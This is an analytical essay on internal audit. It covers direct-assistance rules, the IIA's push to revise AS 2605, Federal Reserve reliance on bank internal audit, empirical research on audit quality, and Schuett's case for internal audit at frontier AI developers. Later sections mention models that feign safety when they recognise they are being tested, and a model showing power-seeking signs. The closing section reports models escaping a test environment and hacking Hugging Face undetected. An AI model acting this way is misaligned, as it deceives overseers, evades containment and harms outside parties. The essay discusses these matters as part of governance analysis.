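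The rules on direct assistance are more detailed than the American ones. A firm can't use internal auditors who lack competence or whose objectivity is under significant threat, and it can't give them procedures that require significant judgement or that concern work they have already reported on to the board or management. Before the internal auditors start, the company must agree in writing to let them follow the firm's instructions without interference. They must also agree in writing to keep the matters the firm specifies confidential, which may mean not telling their own managers.

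None of this applies where national rules forbid direct assistance. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, has banned it since 2014, though UK audit firms may still rely on tests that internal auditors have finished.

Banning direct assistance while allowing ordinary reliance can seem backwards, because the external audit firm has more control over direct assistance. It chooses the sample, gives the instructions and supervises the work, whereas in ordinary reliance it uses a test that somebody else designed months earlier. If the quality of the test were the only concern, direct assistance would often be safer.

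The case for banning direct assistance rests on independence, because internal auditors who provide it do the work of the audit firm's own staff, and a member of the firm's staff who drew a salary from the client would break the independence rules. A reviewer may also treat the results as independent evidence once internal auditors have filled in the firm's own working papers, whereas a finished internal audit file is easier to recognise as internal audit's work. The ban removes this risk but deprives firms of some cheap and well-supervised labour, and a country that trusted its firms to label and review the work properly could reasonably allow direct assistance.

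The PCAOB still allows direct assistance. When it rewrote its standard on confirmations, in which auditors ask banks or customers to verify a balance, the IIA complained that the draft could cast doubt on internal auditors' integrity and competence. According to the IIA, the final September 2023 version addressed the complaint and affirmed that internal auditors "can and do play an important role" in direct assistance.

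### The dispute over AS 2605

The IIA now wants the PCAOB to rewrite AS 2605 itself. The IIA's *IIA Comments in Response to the Request for Public Comment* (2026), a letter sent in August, argues that the standard judges internal auditors by general criteria that are older than the profession's current rules. The PCAOB adopted it in 2003, and the IIA has since replaced its own standards completely. The letter asks for four changes:

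- Firms would judge internal audit's competence and objectivity by whether it conforms with the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards.
- They could base their evaluation on the outside quality assessment that those standards require.
- The criteria for objectivity would reflect the chief audit executive's direct reporting line to the board.
- The criteria for competence would name relevant certificates, including the IIA's own Certified Internal Auditor.

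The IIA's best argument is that inspections would be more predictable if inspectors and firms measured internal audit against the same published benchmark. A firm would know in advance which reliance inspectors were likely to accept, and might no longer repeat tests just to be safe. The IIA believes inspectors may currently apply ad hoc criteria that differ from one audit to the next.

The claim that the criteria are obsolete is weaker. Supervision, experience, access to the board and whether internal auditors have relatives in the department they audit matter as much as they did in 1991, and the letter gives no example of an audit in which the old criteria led to the wrong decision. AS 2605 already lets firms use professional standards as criteria and consider a recent outside quality review. The proposal would make these options the main test.

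The effect would depend on the wording, which The Institute of Internal Auditors has softened. In 2024 it proposed that a firm should ordinarily "ensure" that internal audit had passed an outside assessment. In its August letter it proposes only that a firm "may" use the assessment as a basis for evaluating internal audit, which is close to what firms can do now.

The assessment is also a rather crude check. The IIA requires one every five years, and a company can substitute a self-assessment that an independent person validates. By the fifth year, the chief audit executive who led the function when it passed may have left, and her successor may be taking orders from the finance chief. An assessment of the whole function also doesn't show whether the person who tested the payment software understood it. The IIA has an interest in the outcome, since it writes the proposed benchmark and awards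 the certificate it wants the PCAOB to name.

The IIA points to ISA 610 as an existing model and argues that global accounting networks now follow two different rules. Aligning the two standards might well help those networks, but it wouldn't meet the IIA's main demand, because ISA 610 doesn't make reliance depend on conformity with the IIA's standards either.

The letter's argument about technology is stronger. AS 2605 gives firms no specific criteria for evidence that internal auditors produce with data analytics or AI. If software compares all 250 days of payments with their invoices, sample size isn't a concern, but the firm still needs to know whether the software compared the right fields and what happened to the cases it couldn't match. General criteria about files and supervision don't help much with that.

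The IIA expects a new standard to lower the cost of external audits by making use of the hours that internal auditors already spend on Sarbanes-Oxley. It supports this with the same overstated version of KPMG's figure that it used in May, although the correct figure would also have supported its argument. The IIA also accepts that "reliance is not delegation" and wants the external auditor to keep sole responsibility.

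The PCAOB has so far not taken up the proposal. In June 2026 it asked for comments on its plans for new standards and, according to The IIA, listed the use of internal auditors among the topics it had not identified as potential focus areas. The PCAOB also noted that some commenters wanted it to modernise the remaining standards from 2003. The August letter asks the PCAOB to reconsider. AS 2605 remains in force.

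### Bank supervisors who rely on internal audit

US bank supervisors have recently moved towards relying on internal audit much faster than the PCAOB has. When Federal Reserve examiners find a serious weakness at a bank, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that the bank must fix it. After the bank reports a fix, someone has to confirm that it works. Often internal audit tested the fix first and the examiners then tested it again.

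Aiken and Williams' *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2025) gave the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff new instructions in October 2025. Forvis Mazars' *FRB's New Supervisory Operating Principles* (2025) explains that examiners will rely on internal audit's confirmation, without a second review, if they have rated the bank's internal audit function satisfactory. Roland's *US Fed supervisors told to defer to bank's own enforcement audits* (2025) reports that the same condition applies when supervisors decide whether to end an enforcement action, which is a heavier sanction than a notice.

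The Federal Reserve revised its instructions to staff in April 2026. Its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) calls the changes a significant shift and tells staff not to assume that past practices should continue. Under the revised text, staff should "ordinarily" rely on internal audit's validation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

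Bank examiners could already use the work of an effective internal audit function. The Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing*, a policy issued in 2013 after the financial crisis, set out what the Fed expected of banks' audit functions. The new instructions make relying on internal audit the normal practice.

The change addresses a real problem. The Federal Reserve OIG (2026), the central bank's inspector general, criticised supervisors for closing some findings several months after banks had submitted their evidence. A bank that fixes a weakness in March shouldn't still have an open finding in the winter. But the inspector general attributed the delays mainly to staff who waited for the next annual review of a group of banks to close them. The Federal Reserve could have told staff not to wait for that review and still let them test the banks' fixes.

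In *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, Xiao (2026) reported that risk managers warn the United States is substituting auditors for supervisors, which could compromise independence. Previously, the bank fixed the problem, internal audit confirmed the fix, and an outsider checked it. Now the outside check is normally dropped, and the bank's own employees make the final judgment on whether it has satisfied its supervisor. Executives who want a notice lifted therefore have a new reason to pressure internal auditors.

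A satisfactory rating offers limited protection because it describes the function as a whole at the time of the rating. At Wells Fargo, reports to the audit committee still described an audit as covering sales practices in the branches after the auditors had removed that topic. An examiner who relied on those reports would have been as misinformed as the directors were.

The accounting rules are stricter on this point. An accounting firm has to test some of the internal audit work it uses, however highly it rates internal audit, and it has to do more of the work itself when the risk is high. Bank examiners could do the same with little extra work. Suppose a bank reports 20 repairs and internal audit has wrongly confirmed two of them. If examiners retested five at random, they would have about a 45 percent chance of picking at least one of the two and learning that internal audit's confirmations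 weren't reliable. Without retesting, they would find out only when one of the problems came back.

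## Whether internal audit changes outcomes

Audit firms and bank examiners rely more on internal audit functions they consider good. This makes sense only if good functions lead to more reliable accounts, stronger controls or less misconduct. Researchers have looked for these effects since at least 1981, with mixed results.

The oldest studies examined whether having internal audit at all helps. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) describes three of them, including Uecker and colleagues (1981), who found no evidence that aggressive internal auditors deter managers from fraud. Beasley and colleagues (2000), another of the three, examined 66 SEC enforcement releases from 1987 to 1997 and found that the companies involved were less likely to have an internal audit function than companies without fraud.

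The third was an experiment with 264 participants by Schneider and Wilner (1990). Internal auditing deterred misreporting when the amount was material, the false entry overstated assets, it clearly broke accounting rules, and managers had relatively little to gain. The last condition limits how useful the finding is to boards, which worry about managers with more to gain.

A company that already has internal auditors can't use any of this research to decide whether to pay for better ones. Later researchers have mostly compared good internal audit functions with poor ones.

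### Earnings management

Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, scored internal audit functions on six characteristics, based on the auditing standard that tells external auditors how to judge them. Ege later used a similar score, which gives a company one point for each of these:

- internal auditors with more experience than the median in the sample
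- a larger share of auditors with professional certificates than the median
- more hours of training than the median
- not using internal audit as a training ground for future managers
- a functional reporting line to the audit committee
- a bigger internal audit budget, relative to sales, than the industry average

Prawitt and colleagues compared the scores with two signs of earnings management, the practice of adjusting the accounts to show the profit managers want. The first is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations bring in. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets reports a profit of $80 million, but its operations bring in only $50 million in cash. Its accruals are $30 million, or 3 percent of assets. If a statistical model predicts 1 percent for a company like this, the other 2 percent, or $20 million, is abnormal.

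In the version Ege describes, the model bases its prediction on the company's size, its property and equipment, and its revenue growth minus any rise in customers' unpaid bills. The abnormal part is whatever the model can't explain, which may be there because managers inflated the profit or because the company had an unusual year.

The second sign is a profit that meets or barely beats analysts' forecasts, because a finance chief who is one cent per share short has a strong reason to adjust the accounts to make up the difference.

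Prawitt and colleagues conclude that better internal audit goes with less earnings management on both measures. But in Ege's summary of the same results, higher scores went only with smaller downward abnormal accruals. This fits the idea that good auditors stop managers from concentrating losses in one bad year to make later years look better. The scores had no relationship with upward abnormal accruals, which inflate profits and are what most investors fear.

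The forecast results are also mixed. Companies that just missed their forecast had better internal audit than those that just met it, as one would expect if good auditors make it harder to adjust earnings to meet a forecast. But if weak internal audit helps companies reach their forecasts, those that just met them should also have had weaker internal audit than companies whose earnings were further from the forecast, and they didn't.

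The score may be part of the problem, because it lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. A team of experienced, certified, well-trained and well-funded auditors gets four points out of six, above the average of 3.3 in Ege's sample, even if it reports to the finance chief and its members all hope to take jobs under him next year. An external auditor following the PCAOB's rules could refuse to use any of that team's work.

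Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) measured competence and independence separately in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*. They surveyed 189 heads of internal audit at companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, about fiscal 2009. They measured competence by the average hourly cost of the internal audit budget. They measured independence by asking how much influence the audit committee had over internal audit, relative to management's influence, across several aspects of oversight.

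Internal auditors improved the quality of financial reporting only when they were both competent and independent. This supports the PCAOB's reliance rule, which requires both. However, hourly cost is a rough measure of competence, since a team in Manhattan costs more than an equally good one in Ohio.

Abbott and colleagues also explain why they didn't measure independence by asking whom the auditors report to. In earlier research, 96 percent of heads of internal audit agreed that they reported to the audit committee. Because nearly all of them gave the same answer, the question can't be used to tell independent functions from dependent ones, and the reporting line may be only ceremonial.

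Abnormal accruals are also a doubtful indicator of fraud. Ege cites research by Price and colleagues that found little or no correlation between such measures and detected cases of intentional misconduct.

### Misconduct

Ege looked directly at misconduct in a sample of 617 companies from 2000 to 2009. The sample contains 1,398 company-years, each of which is one company's answers for one year. He counted a company-year as misconduct if it fell within the period covered by a US government enforcement action for fraud, other intentional misconduct or foreign bribery, or by a shareholder lawsuit that ended in a settlement. Almost 10 percent of the company-years met this definition.

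The internal audit functions looked different in those years:

| Average | Years with alleged misconduct | Other years |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score, from 0 to 6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Auditors' experience in internal audit | 5.1 years | 6.5 years |
| Auditors with a professional certificate | 49% | 63% |
| Training per auditor | 54 hours | 52 hours |

Such averages can mislead because industries differ. Utilities had the best internal audit in the sample and misconduct in 3 percent of company-years, while computer and electronics companies had lower scores and misconduct in 25 percent. Utilities may behave better for reasons unrelated to internal audit. Ege therefore adjusted for industry, year, company size, debt, board independence, the audit committee's accounting expertise and the external auditor's quality.

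The relationship remained after these adjustments. For a company that is average in every respect, the model's estimated risk of misconduct is 1.6 percent a year. An internal audit score one standard deviation higher, or about 1.3 points, is associated with a risk about half a percentage point lower. The average difference across the actual companies, including the riskiest, is about 2.3 percentage points, or about 76 cases instead of 99 per 1,000 company-years.

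Ege also split the score statistically into competence and objectivity. Greater competence was associated with less misconduct, but objectivity showed no effect after his adjustments, and he found no sign that the two depended on each other. When he tested the six characteristics separately, only the share of certified auditors was statistically significant.

Ege's result seems to contradict that of Abbott and colleagues, but his measure of objectivity was weak. It depended mostly on the formal reporting line, which existed in 87 percent of the company-years, and on the size of the budget, which has little to do with objectivity. Ege warns against concluding that objectivity doesn't matter. Abbott and colleagues studied a different outcome, but their question about who has influence is closer to what independence means.

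A direct reporting line may backfire if internal auditors aren't protected. Ege cites an experiment by Norman and colleagues (2010) in which internal auditors played down the risk of management fraud more when they reported directly to the audit committee. They feared that the committee would overreact and that managers would retaliate. The experiment is a good argument for letting the committee control the chief audit executive's pay and dismissal in addition to receiving her reports.

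Ege found a similar but weaker relationship for misconduct outside the accounts, such as bribing foreign officials. The overall score was still significant, but neither competence nor objectivity was significant separately. External auditors concentrate on the accounts, so internal audit may be the audit committee's main source of information about this kind of misconduct.

### What a disclosed weakness means

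Internal auditors spend much of their time testing controls, so material weaknesses should be a more direct measure of their work than lawsuits. In a study of 214 companies, those whose internal auditors had more education disclosed fewer material weaknesses under Section 404. Companies also disclosed fewer when internal audit built quality checks into its fieldwork, audited activities related to financial reporting, and followed up on problems it had found.

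A company discloses only the material weaknesses that somebody has found. Suppose 20 of 100 companies with poor internal audit have a material weakness and half of those 20 discover it, so 10 disclose one. Among 100 companies with good internal audit, only 15 have a material weakness, but 80 percent of those discover it, so 12 disclose one. The second group therefore looks worse when judged by disclosures, even though its controls are better.

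Better detection would therefore increase disclosures, so it can't easily explain why companies with better-educated auditors disclose less. Prevention could explain it, and so could early discovery, because a fault that internal audit finds in March and management repairs by June need not appear in a conclusion about controls as of December 31. But wealthier companies may be able to afford both educated auditors and good accounting systems. An educated team may also be better at arguing for a material weakness to be classified as only a significant deficiency.

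Disclosed weaknesses carry information about the quality of the accounts. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation* reports that companies with disclosed deficiencies had larger abnormal accruals, both positive and negative, than comparable companies. This pattern suggests honest errors more than deliberate inflation, which would mostly push profits up. The accounts of companies whose auditors confirmed a repair then improved relative to those of companies that hadn't fixed their controls. If disclosures reflected only better detection, the companies that made them should not have had larger abnormal accruals.

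Even so, a high count of weaknesses is hard to interpret. Ege compared the companies in his sample, which had volunteered for a survey about internal audit, with similar companies that hadn't. The volunteers disclosed material weaknesses in 8.4 percent of years, compared with 5.2 percent for the others. The volunteers may have had worse controls, looked harder for faults, or joined the survey because they already knew they had a problem.

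### Using internal audit to train managers

Many companies hire internal auditors intending to move them into management later, or send promising employees to internal audit briefly before promoting them. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) estimates that over half of companies with an internal audit function do this, and finds that external auditors charge those companies higher fees.

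Fee data alone can't show why companies with rotation schemes pay more for their audits, because big companies with complicated accounts may be more likely to run such schemes and cost more to audit anyway. Messier and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment, in which external auditors rated internal auditors in a function with a rotation scheme as less objective, but not less competent, than those in an ordinary one. If external auditors relied less on the internal auditors' work, the accounting firm would have to do more testing and would charge a higher fee.

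The experiment shows what external auditors believe, which is enough to explain the fees, but it doesn't show that internal auditors were lenient toward their future bosses. Ege found no significant link between training grounds and misconduct when he tested them separately, although he cites work by Christ and colleagues in which training grounds were associated with a higher risk of misleading accounts.

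Companies may also benefit later from managers who have worked in internal audit. In *The Influence of Management's Internal Audit Experience on Earnings Management*, Ege, Seidel and colleagues (2022) asked whether companies run by such managers manage their earnings less. They report an important reduction in real earnings management, in which managers change the business instead of the bookkeeping, for example by cancelling useful research to reach a profit target. Auditors have trouble catching this practice because it often breaks no accounting rule.

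Rotating staff through internal audit may weaken current audits of the finance department but produce better finance managers ten years later. No one seems to have measured both effects in the same companies. To gain the better managers without weakening the most sensitive audits, a company could rotate junior staff and keep career auditors in charge of audits that involve senior finance jobs.

### Whether the outsourcing ban was right

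Section 201 of Sarbanes-Oxley bars a company's external auditor from also doing its internal audit work. Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2012), in *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, tested whether combining the two roles had been harmful.

Prawitt and colleagues set out two opposing arguments about how outsourcing internal audit to the external auditor affects the riskiness of a company's accounts. The risk could rise because an accounting firm that earns extra fees from a client may be afraid to challenge its accounts. But it could also fall, because a firm that has spent the year inside the client's warehouses and computer systems knows more when it audits the financial statements.

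The evidence fit the second prediction better. Before the ban, companies that outsourced internal audit work to their external auditor had a lower risk of misleading or fraudulent accounts than companies that kept the work in-house or gave it to another firm. Prawitt and colleagues conclude that the ban did not succeed in improving financial reporting.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Companies chose whom to hire, and an accounting firm worried about its reputation might have declined extra work from its riskiest clients, so the clients it accepted for that work may have been safer to begin with. The comparison also covers only the years before the ban, so it can't show whether the accounts of companies that had to change provider got worse afterwards.

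Using one firm for both internal and external audit could also improve accounts on average and still be dangerous in rare cases. If it slightly improved the accounts of 999 companies and helped hide a collapse at the thousandth, the average would look good, but Congress might still have been right to ban it. The ban also prevents firms from reviewing their own work, which a measure of accounting risk doesn't capture.

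The evidence on outsourcing in general is no clearer. Ege found no significant relationship between misconduct and the share of internal audit work done by outside providers. Abbott and colleagues treat a large outside provider as a possible threat to independence, because in-house auditors may worry that it will replace them.

### Remote and AI-assisted audits

The pandemic forced internal auditors to work from home. For *Evidence on internal audit effectiveness from transitioning to remote audits*, Eulerich, Wagener and Wood (2022) surveyed auditors who had done both remote and in-person audits. Overall, the auditors saw no difference between the two in efficiency, effectiveness or how much others relied on the results, though those with more experience of remote audits viewed them more favourably. Support from the people being audited, rather than from management or the audit committee,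 was central to success.

*Implications of the COVID-19 pandemic on internal auditing*, based on five interviews in German retail and manufacturing, also describes a remarkably quick and efficient change. But auditors can't easily tell what they missed. An auditor who checks a warehouse by video sees only what the person holding the camera shows her, and if that person avoids one corner, the auditor may still remember the audit as a success.

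Evidence on AI is also mostly about speed. *Leveraging ChatGPT for enhancing the internal audit process* (Emett, Eulerich and Wood, 2024) describes how the energy company Uniper used ChatGPT in parts of audit preparation, fieldwork and reporting. In its first tests, Uniper estimated efficiency gains of 50 to 80 percent for various processes. These gains apply to single tasks. If writing the report takes a tenth of an audit's hours, saving 80 percent of that time shortens the audit by 8 percent.

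Most internal auditors have been slow to adopt AI tools. Ostojic (2025), in *On the Frontlines*, cites a survey by the software company AuditBoard in which 41 percent of audit teams reported using generative AI, but far fewer used it in any one stage of an audit. In fieldwork, where auditors gather evidence, 6 percent used it. KPMG's *Revolutionizing internal controls*, based on responses from about 3,900 audit and risk leaders in April 2026, still describes AI in internal audit as at an early stage.

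AI models have improved a lot since Uniper's tests, so its estimates may now be too low. But neither Uniper's estimates nor the adoption surveys show whether auditors who use AI find more faults. A company could test this by hiding a few false invoices among its real ones and giving the same files to auditors who use AI and auditors who don't.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Companies don't have to disclose their internal auditors' skills, budget or independence, so researchers have to ask for this information. *Internal audit quality and earnings management* (Ismael and Kamel, 2021) uses 115 responses to a questionnaire posted to heads of internal audit at UK listed companies. Those who were proud of their department may have been more likely to reply, and all respondents were assessing their own work.

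Much of the American research uses one database, which the IIA built from its survey of chief audit executives. They answer so that they can compare their departments with others in the same industry. The IIA provides the data in confidence, so outsiders can't easily check the results. The IIA also has an interest in what researchers find. The early records don't include company names, so Ege identified the companies by matching reported assets, revenue and staff numbers with public accounts. He also removed some impossible answers, such as departments where more than 100 percent of the auditors held a certificate.

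The circle of researchers is also small. David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, co-wrote six of these papers: both by Prawitt and colleagues, the one on training grounds, and the later ones on managers' experience, remote audits and Uniper. This is not improper, but papers from overlapping teams confirm one another less strongly than papers from independent teams would.

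However large the sample, a correlation between better internal audit and less misconduct wouldn't show that one causes the other. A careful board may hire both good internal auditors and an honest chief executive. The company would then have better internal audit and less misconduct even if the auditors deterred nobody. Causation may also run the other way, because an executive who plans to falsify the accounts has reason to keep internal audit cheap and inexperienced.

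Companies also improve internal audit after a scandal. Ege compared 217 company-years from companies with misconduct to 217 from similar companies without it. The companies with misconduct had less competent internal auditors while it was happening but later caught up, apparently by hiring people with more experience and certificates. He reads this as a sign that boards believe internal audit deters misconduct, though their belief is not evidence that it does. Some companies have less choice about making changes. Amgen, a drug company, agreed to set up an internal audit programme for healthcare compliance in a settlement with the US government over illegal marketing.

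Ege tried to isolate the effect with an instrumental variable, something that affects the quality of a company's internal audit but has no other connection with its misconduct. He first tried the average quality score of other companies in the same industry. This predicted a company's own score, but the part of quality it predicted had no significant relationship with misconduct. He then tried a listing on the NYSE, which requires internal audit, but this didn't predict quality. Ege acknowledges that his main result should be read with this failure in mind.

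A rule change would give researchers a better chance of measuring internal audit's effect, because it affects careful and careless companies alike. Nasdaq's abandoned 2013 proposal would have forced many companies to set up internal audit at the same time. If the SEC approves the NYSE's plan to give newly listed companies five years to set it up, researchers could compare companies that listed shortly before the change with those that listed shortly after. But if the exemption from attestation takes effect at the same time, they won't be able to tell which of the two changes caused any difference.

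### Which findings hold up

The best-supported finding is that external auditors trust internal auditors less when the internal auditors expect to become managers. Messier and colleagues tested this in an experiment, so the result doesn't depend on which companies chose to run rotation schemes. The higher fees are also consistent with this finding.

The correlation Ege found between competent internal audit and less misconduct is also fairly robust. It appeared in each of the shorter periods he tested and remained when he accounted for material weaknesses. But it is not a reliable estimate of how much misconduct a company would prevent by hiring better auditors, and the true effect could be much smaller than a quarter.

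A correlation may be enough for investors, who would want to know about a weak internal audit function even if it were only a symptom of a bad company. Ege found that his quality score helped to predict accounting misconduct even when combined with an existing formula that predicts misstatements from warning signs in the accounts, such as unusual accruals. But if companies had to publish such a score, some would pay for certificates to raise it, and the score would then predict misconduct less well.

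The evidence that independence matters is thinner and comes mainly from Abbott and colleagues' survey of a single year. Their argument against relying on the formal reporting line is stronger because it doesn't depend on a causal claim. Since 96 percent of heads of internal audit say they have such a line, a board can learn almost nothing about its own auditors from the fact that they have one.

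## The argument for internal audit at frontier AI developers

Almost none of the research on internal audit concerns AI, so the case for using it at frontier AI developers rests more on reasoning than on data. Schuett (2023) made that case in detail in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, and a revised version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2024. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in mind. He proposes an internal audit team at each company to assess how well it manages the risk that its models seriously harm the public, by accident or through misuse.

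### Four premises

Schuett doesn't number his premises, but the argument comes down to these:

1. A developer's methods of managing risk may be ineffective without anyone noticing.
2. The board depends on management for what it knows about those risks, and management has reasons to play them down.
3. A team that is independent of management and reports to the board can find the faults and give the board a truer picture.
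4. The benefits of such a team outweigh its costs.

Faults in a developer's risk management can go unnoticed because its models keep changing. Larger models can gain abilities that nobody predicted, so a risk assessment that suited last year's model may miss important risks in this year's. Staff may overlook a risk, misjudge how likely or severe it is, accept too much of it, or fail to reduce it as far as they intended.

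The board is badly placed to notice any of this because many directors work part-time and read what executives send them. Schuett gives the example of a head of research who plays down a new model's dangers because releasing it would benefit their career. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party has to rely on another that knows more and wants something different.

Internal audit would give the board a second source of information about risk. The chief risk officer would report how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive would report how far the board can trust that estimate, noting, for example, any flaws in the method behind it.

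Schuett also wants the team to be a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to internal audit, which doesn't answer to the research lead and could take the case to the board. The information would also stay inside the company, which matters if publishing it could do harm. Schuett concedes that this isn't a typical job for internal auditors. In a team of three or four people it might also be hard to keep a source secret, since a research lead who faces questions about one model can probably guess who complained.

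The four premises don't establish that the board will act on what internal audit finds. Schuett writes that the board could "engage with senior management" to fix the problems, so he also has to assume that directors are able and willing to do so.

### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The first version addressed "AGI labs", companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). The second addresses frontier AI developers, whatever their stated goal. It leaves out the first version's instructions for setting up an internal audit team and moves one of the four original benefits, that such a team signals responsibility, to a closing remark.

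The list of limitations changed more. In 2023 Schuett acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence for the benefits he claimed, and that studies from other industries measured different things and might not apply to AI. The 2024 list omits this point, although he still calls for empirical research in the article. The new list instead includes the danger that senior management will capture the internal audit function. Schuett also discusses how to coordinate internal audit with other checks, and argues that regulation will eventually be necessary. The revision is more realistic about office politics, but the evidence for internal audit's benefits hadn't improved enough to justify dropping the earlier warning about how little there was.

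In both versions, Schuett reported that, judging by public information, none of the three developers seemed to have an internal audit team. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, did have one.

### Safety teams and outside evaluators

Developers already employ safety researchers and pay outsiders to look for faults. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests by METR for dangerous capabilities, by Apollo Research for deception and by Irregular for hacking skills, along with standard security certificates. A sceptic could say that faults at these companies already get noticed, and that another team would only repeat the work.

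But most of these checks concern a model or a narrow technical claim. Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that anyone checks a developer's governance as a whole, or whether the developer complies with its own safety framework, the published rules by which it assesses and limits severe risks. They add that current external checks mostly don't cover the use of powerful models inside the company before release. Schuett warns that a board might therefore believe that its safety framework works, unaware that the company never implemented parts of it.

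Safety teams can't easily fill this gap. If the board asked whether the tests for dangerous capabilities were any good, the team that designed them would be reviewing its own work. Anthropic has come closer by setting up a team to demonstrate how its methods for making models behave as intended could fail. But that team's mandate is to find faults in the science, and an executive can ignore a sound scientific result.

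Schuett recommends that developers commission governance audits from outside firms in addition to having an internal team. He expects insiders to see more, because they are there all year, pick up the company's unwritten norms, and can look at research that a developer wouldn't show to outsiders. But an internal team would have much less to add if the developer gave an outside auditor the same access all year round.

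More checks can also confuse a board if each one measures risk differently. Schuett therefore wants the teams to share terms and thresholds and, where appropriate, submit a single integrated report. But teams that write a report together may negotiate away a disagreement that the directors ought to see.

### Whether auditors could find the faults

Few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests that developers hire auditors and AI governance experts and train each group in the other's field. He also expects AI tools to help. The shortage matters less for some questions. Only a specialist can judge whether a test of a model's hacking skills was hard enough, but an ordinary auditor can find out whether anybody ran the test before the release date.

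The lack of a settled standard is a more serious problem. Auditors of financial controls can use COSO's framework, but Schuett acknowledges that there is no audit methodology for frontier AI, that best practices are still emerging, and that anything written now could soon be out of date.

A developer's own safety framework can partly substitute for a standard. If the framework requires a certain test before release, an auditor can check whether it was done, just as she checks whether a second person approved a payment. The board then learns whether the company's controls operate as written. Without agreed criteria, the auditor has a harder time judging whether those controls are well designed, and a developer could pass every such audit by writing a framework that requires little.

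AI also weakens one of the internal auditor's best tools, which is repeating a check. An invoice stays the same when an auditor rechecks a payment, but Schuett notes that a future model might recognise that it is under assessment and pretend to be safe. Repeating the assessment might then give the same reassuring result, and the auditor would confirm a wrong conclusion.

Even a capable team may not report what it finds. Schuett accepts that executives often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and surveys of chief audit executives support this. The pressure may be worse at a young company that is still run by its founder and pays its auditors partly in shares. Schuett proposes complementing internal audit with outside auditors, independent testers and ethics boards. This helps only if those outsiders can see the internal auditors' drafts and talk to the auditors privately, because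 otherwise they have no way of knowing what the auditors left out.

### Boards that can't or won't act

Suppose the chief audit executive reports that a test underestimates a model's hacking ability because the testers gave the model too little time. Directors who don't understand the test will probably ask the head of research whether the problem is serious, which means they are relying on management again. Internal audit can't give directors the understanding they need on its own, but a board could avoid this reliance by recruiting a technically skilled director or paying for its own adviser.

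Some boards understand the report but lack the power to act on it. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

One can read this episode as an argument both for and against internal audit. The directors explained very little publicly, and a documented report from an independent team might have given them something to show employees and investors. But it might have made no difference to employees who wanted Altman back, many of whom stood to gain from the company's growth.

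Schuett's call for regulation partly responds to this weakness. He doesn't want developers to "grade their own homework" and thinks the law may eventually have to require internal audit, as it does for banks in the European Union. Such a law could make a company create an internal audit team, but it would do less to help a board that was afraid of its chief executive.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the costs

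Schuett suggests starting with a chief audit executive and two other full-time employees, whose salaries would be a minor expense for a company that trains frontier models. Delay could cost much more. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Repairing the methods and repeating the assessment might have taken further weeks or months. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, a four-week delay would take up about a quarter of the time between releases.

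Schuett replies that such a delay would be good for society and may also be good for the company. He points out that Alphabet's share price fell by 9 percent, or $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is a poor example because internal auditors review how a company manages risk. They would be unlikely to check the answers in a demonstration, so they probably wouldn't have prevented the fall.

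A calculation with invented figures illustrates the dispute. Suppose an internal audit team costs a developer $55 million a year, $5 million in salaries and $50 million in delays. Suppose also that a severe incident would do $10 billion of damage and has a 5 percent chance in any year, so the expected loss is $500 million a year. The team then pays for itself if it reduces the chance of an incident by 11 percent, from 5 percent to about 4.45 percent.

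If only a tenth of the damage fell on the developer and the rest on other people, the developer's own expected loss would be $50 million, which is less than the $55 million the team costs. Even a team that removed the risk completely would lose the company money, although society would gain a great deal. With numbers like these, Schuett is right that developers ought to have internal audit, but wrong to expect that it will be in their own interest. This gap between the company's interest and society's is a better reason for regulation than general distrust of the companies.

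Nobody knows whether internal audit would reduce the risk by 11 percent, or at all. Ege found that companies with better internal audit had about a quarter less misconduct. A reduction that large would be more than enough, but the finding is a correlation, and it comes from ordinary companies whose misconduct mostly involved their accounts.

Internal audit could increase risk if people relaxed because of it. In 2023 Schuett dismissed this worry because he doubted that anyone at a developer would rely too much on the team. He may be right about the engineers, but investors and officials know less and may see only that an audit team exists. Schuett expects the first developer with such a team to get most of the good publicity, which could come before the team had found anything. The 2024 version of his paper notes a related concern about external audit, that being seen to be audited can matter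 more to a company's legitimacy than the substance of the audit.

### The warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a closed testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's employees didn't know for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

Two employees had warned top executives months earlier, the New York Times reported in September. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the story's opening, describes emails in which they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, but the claim that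 no extra security protocols followed comes from the employees.

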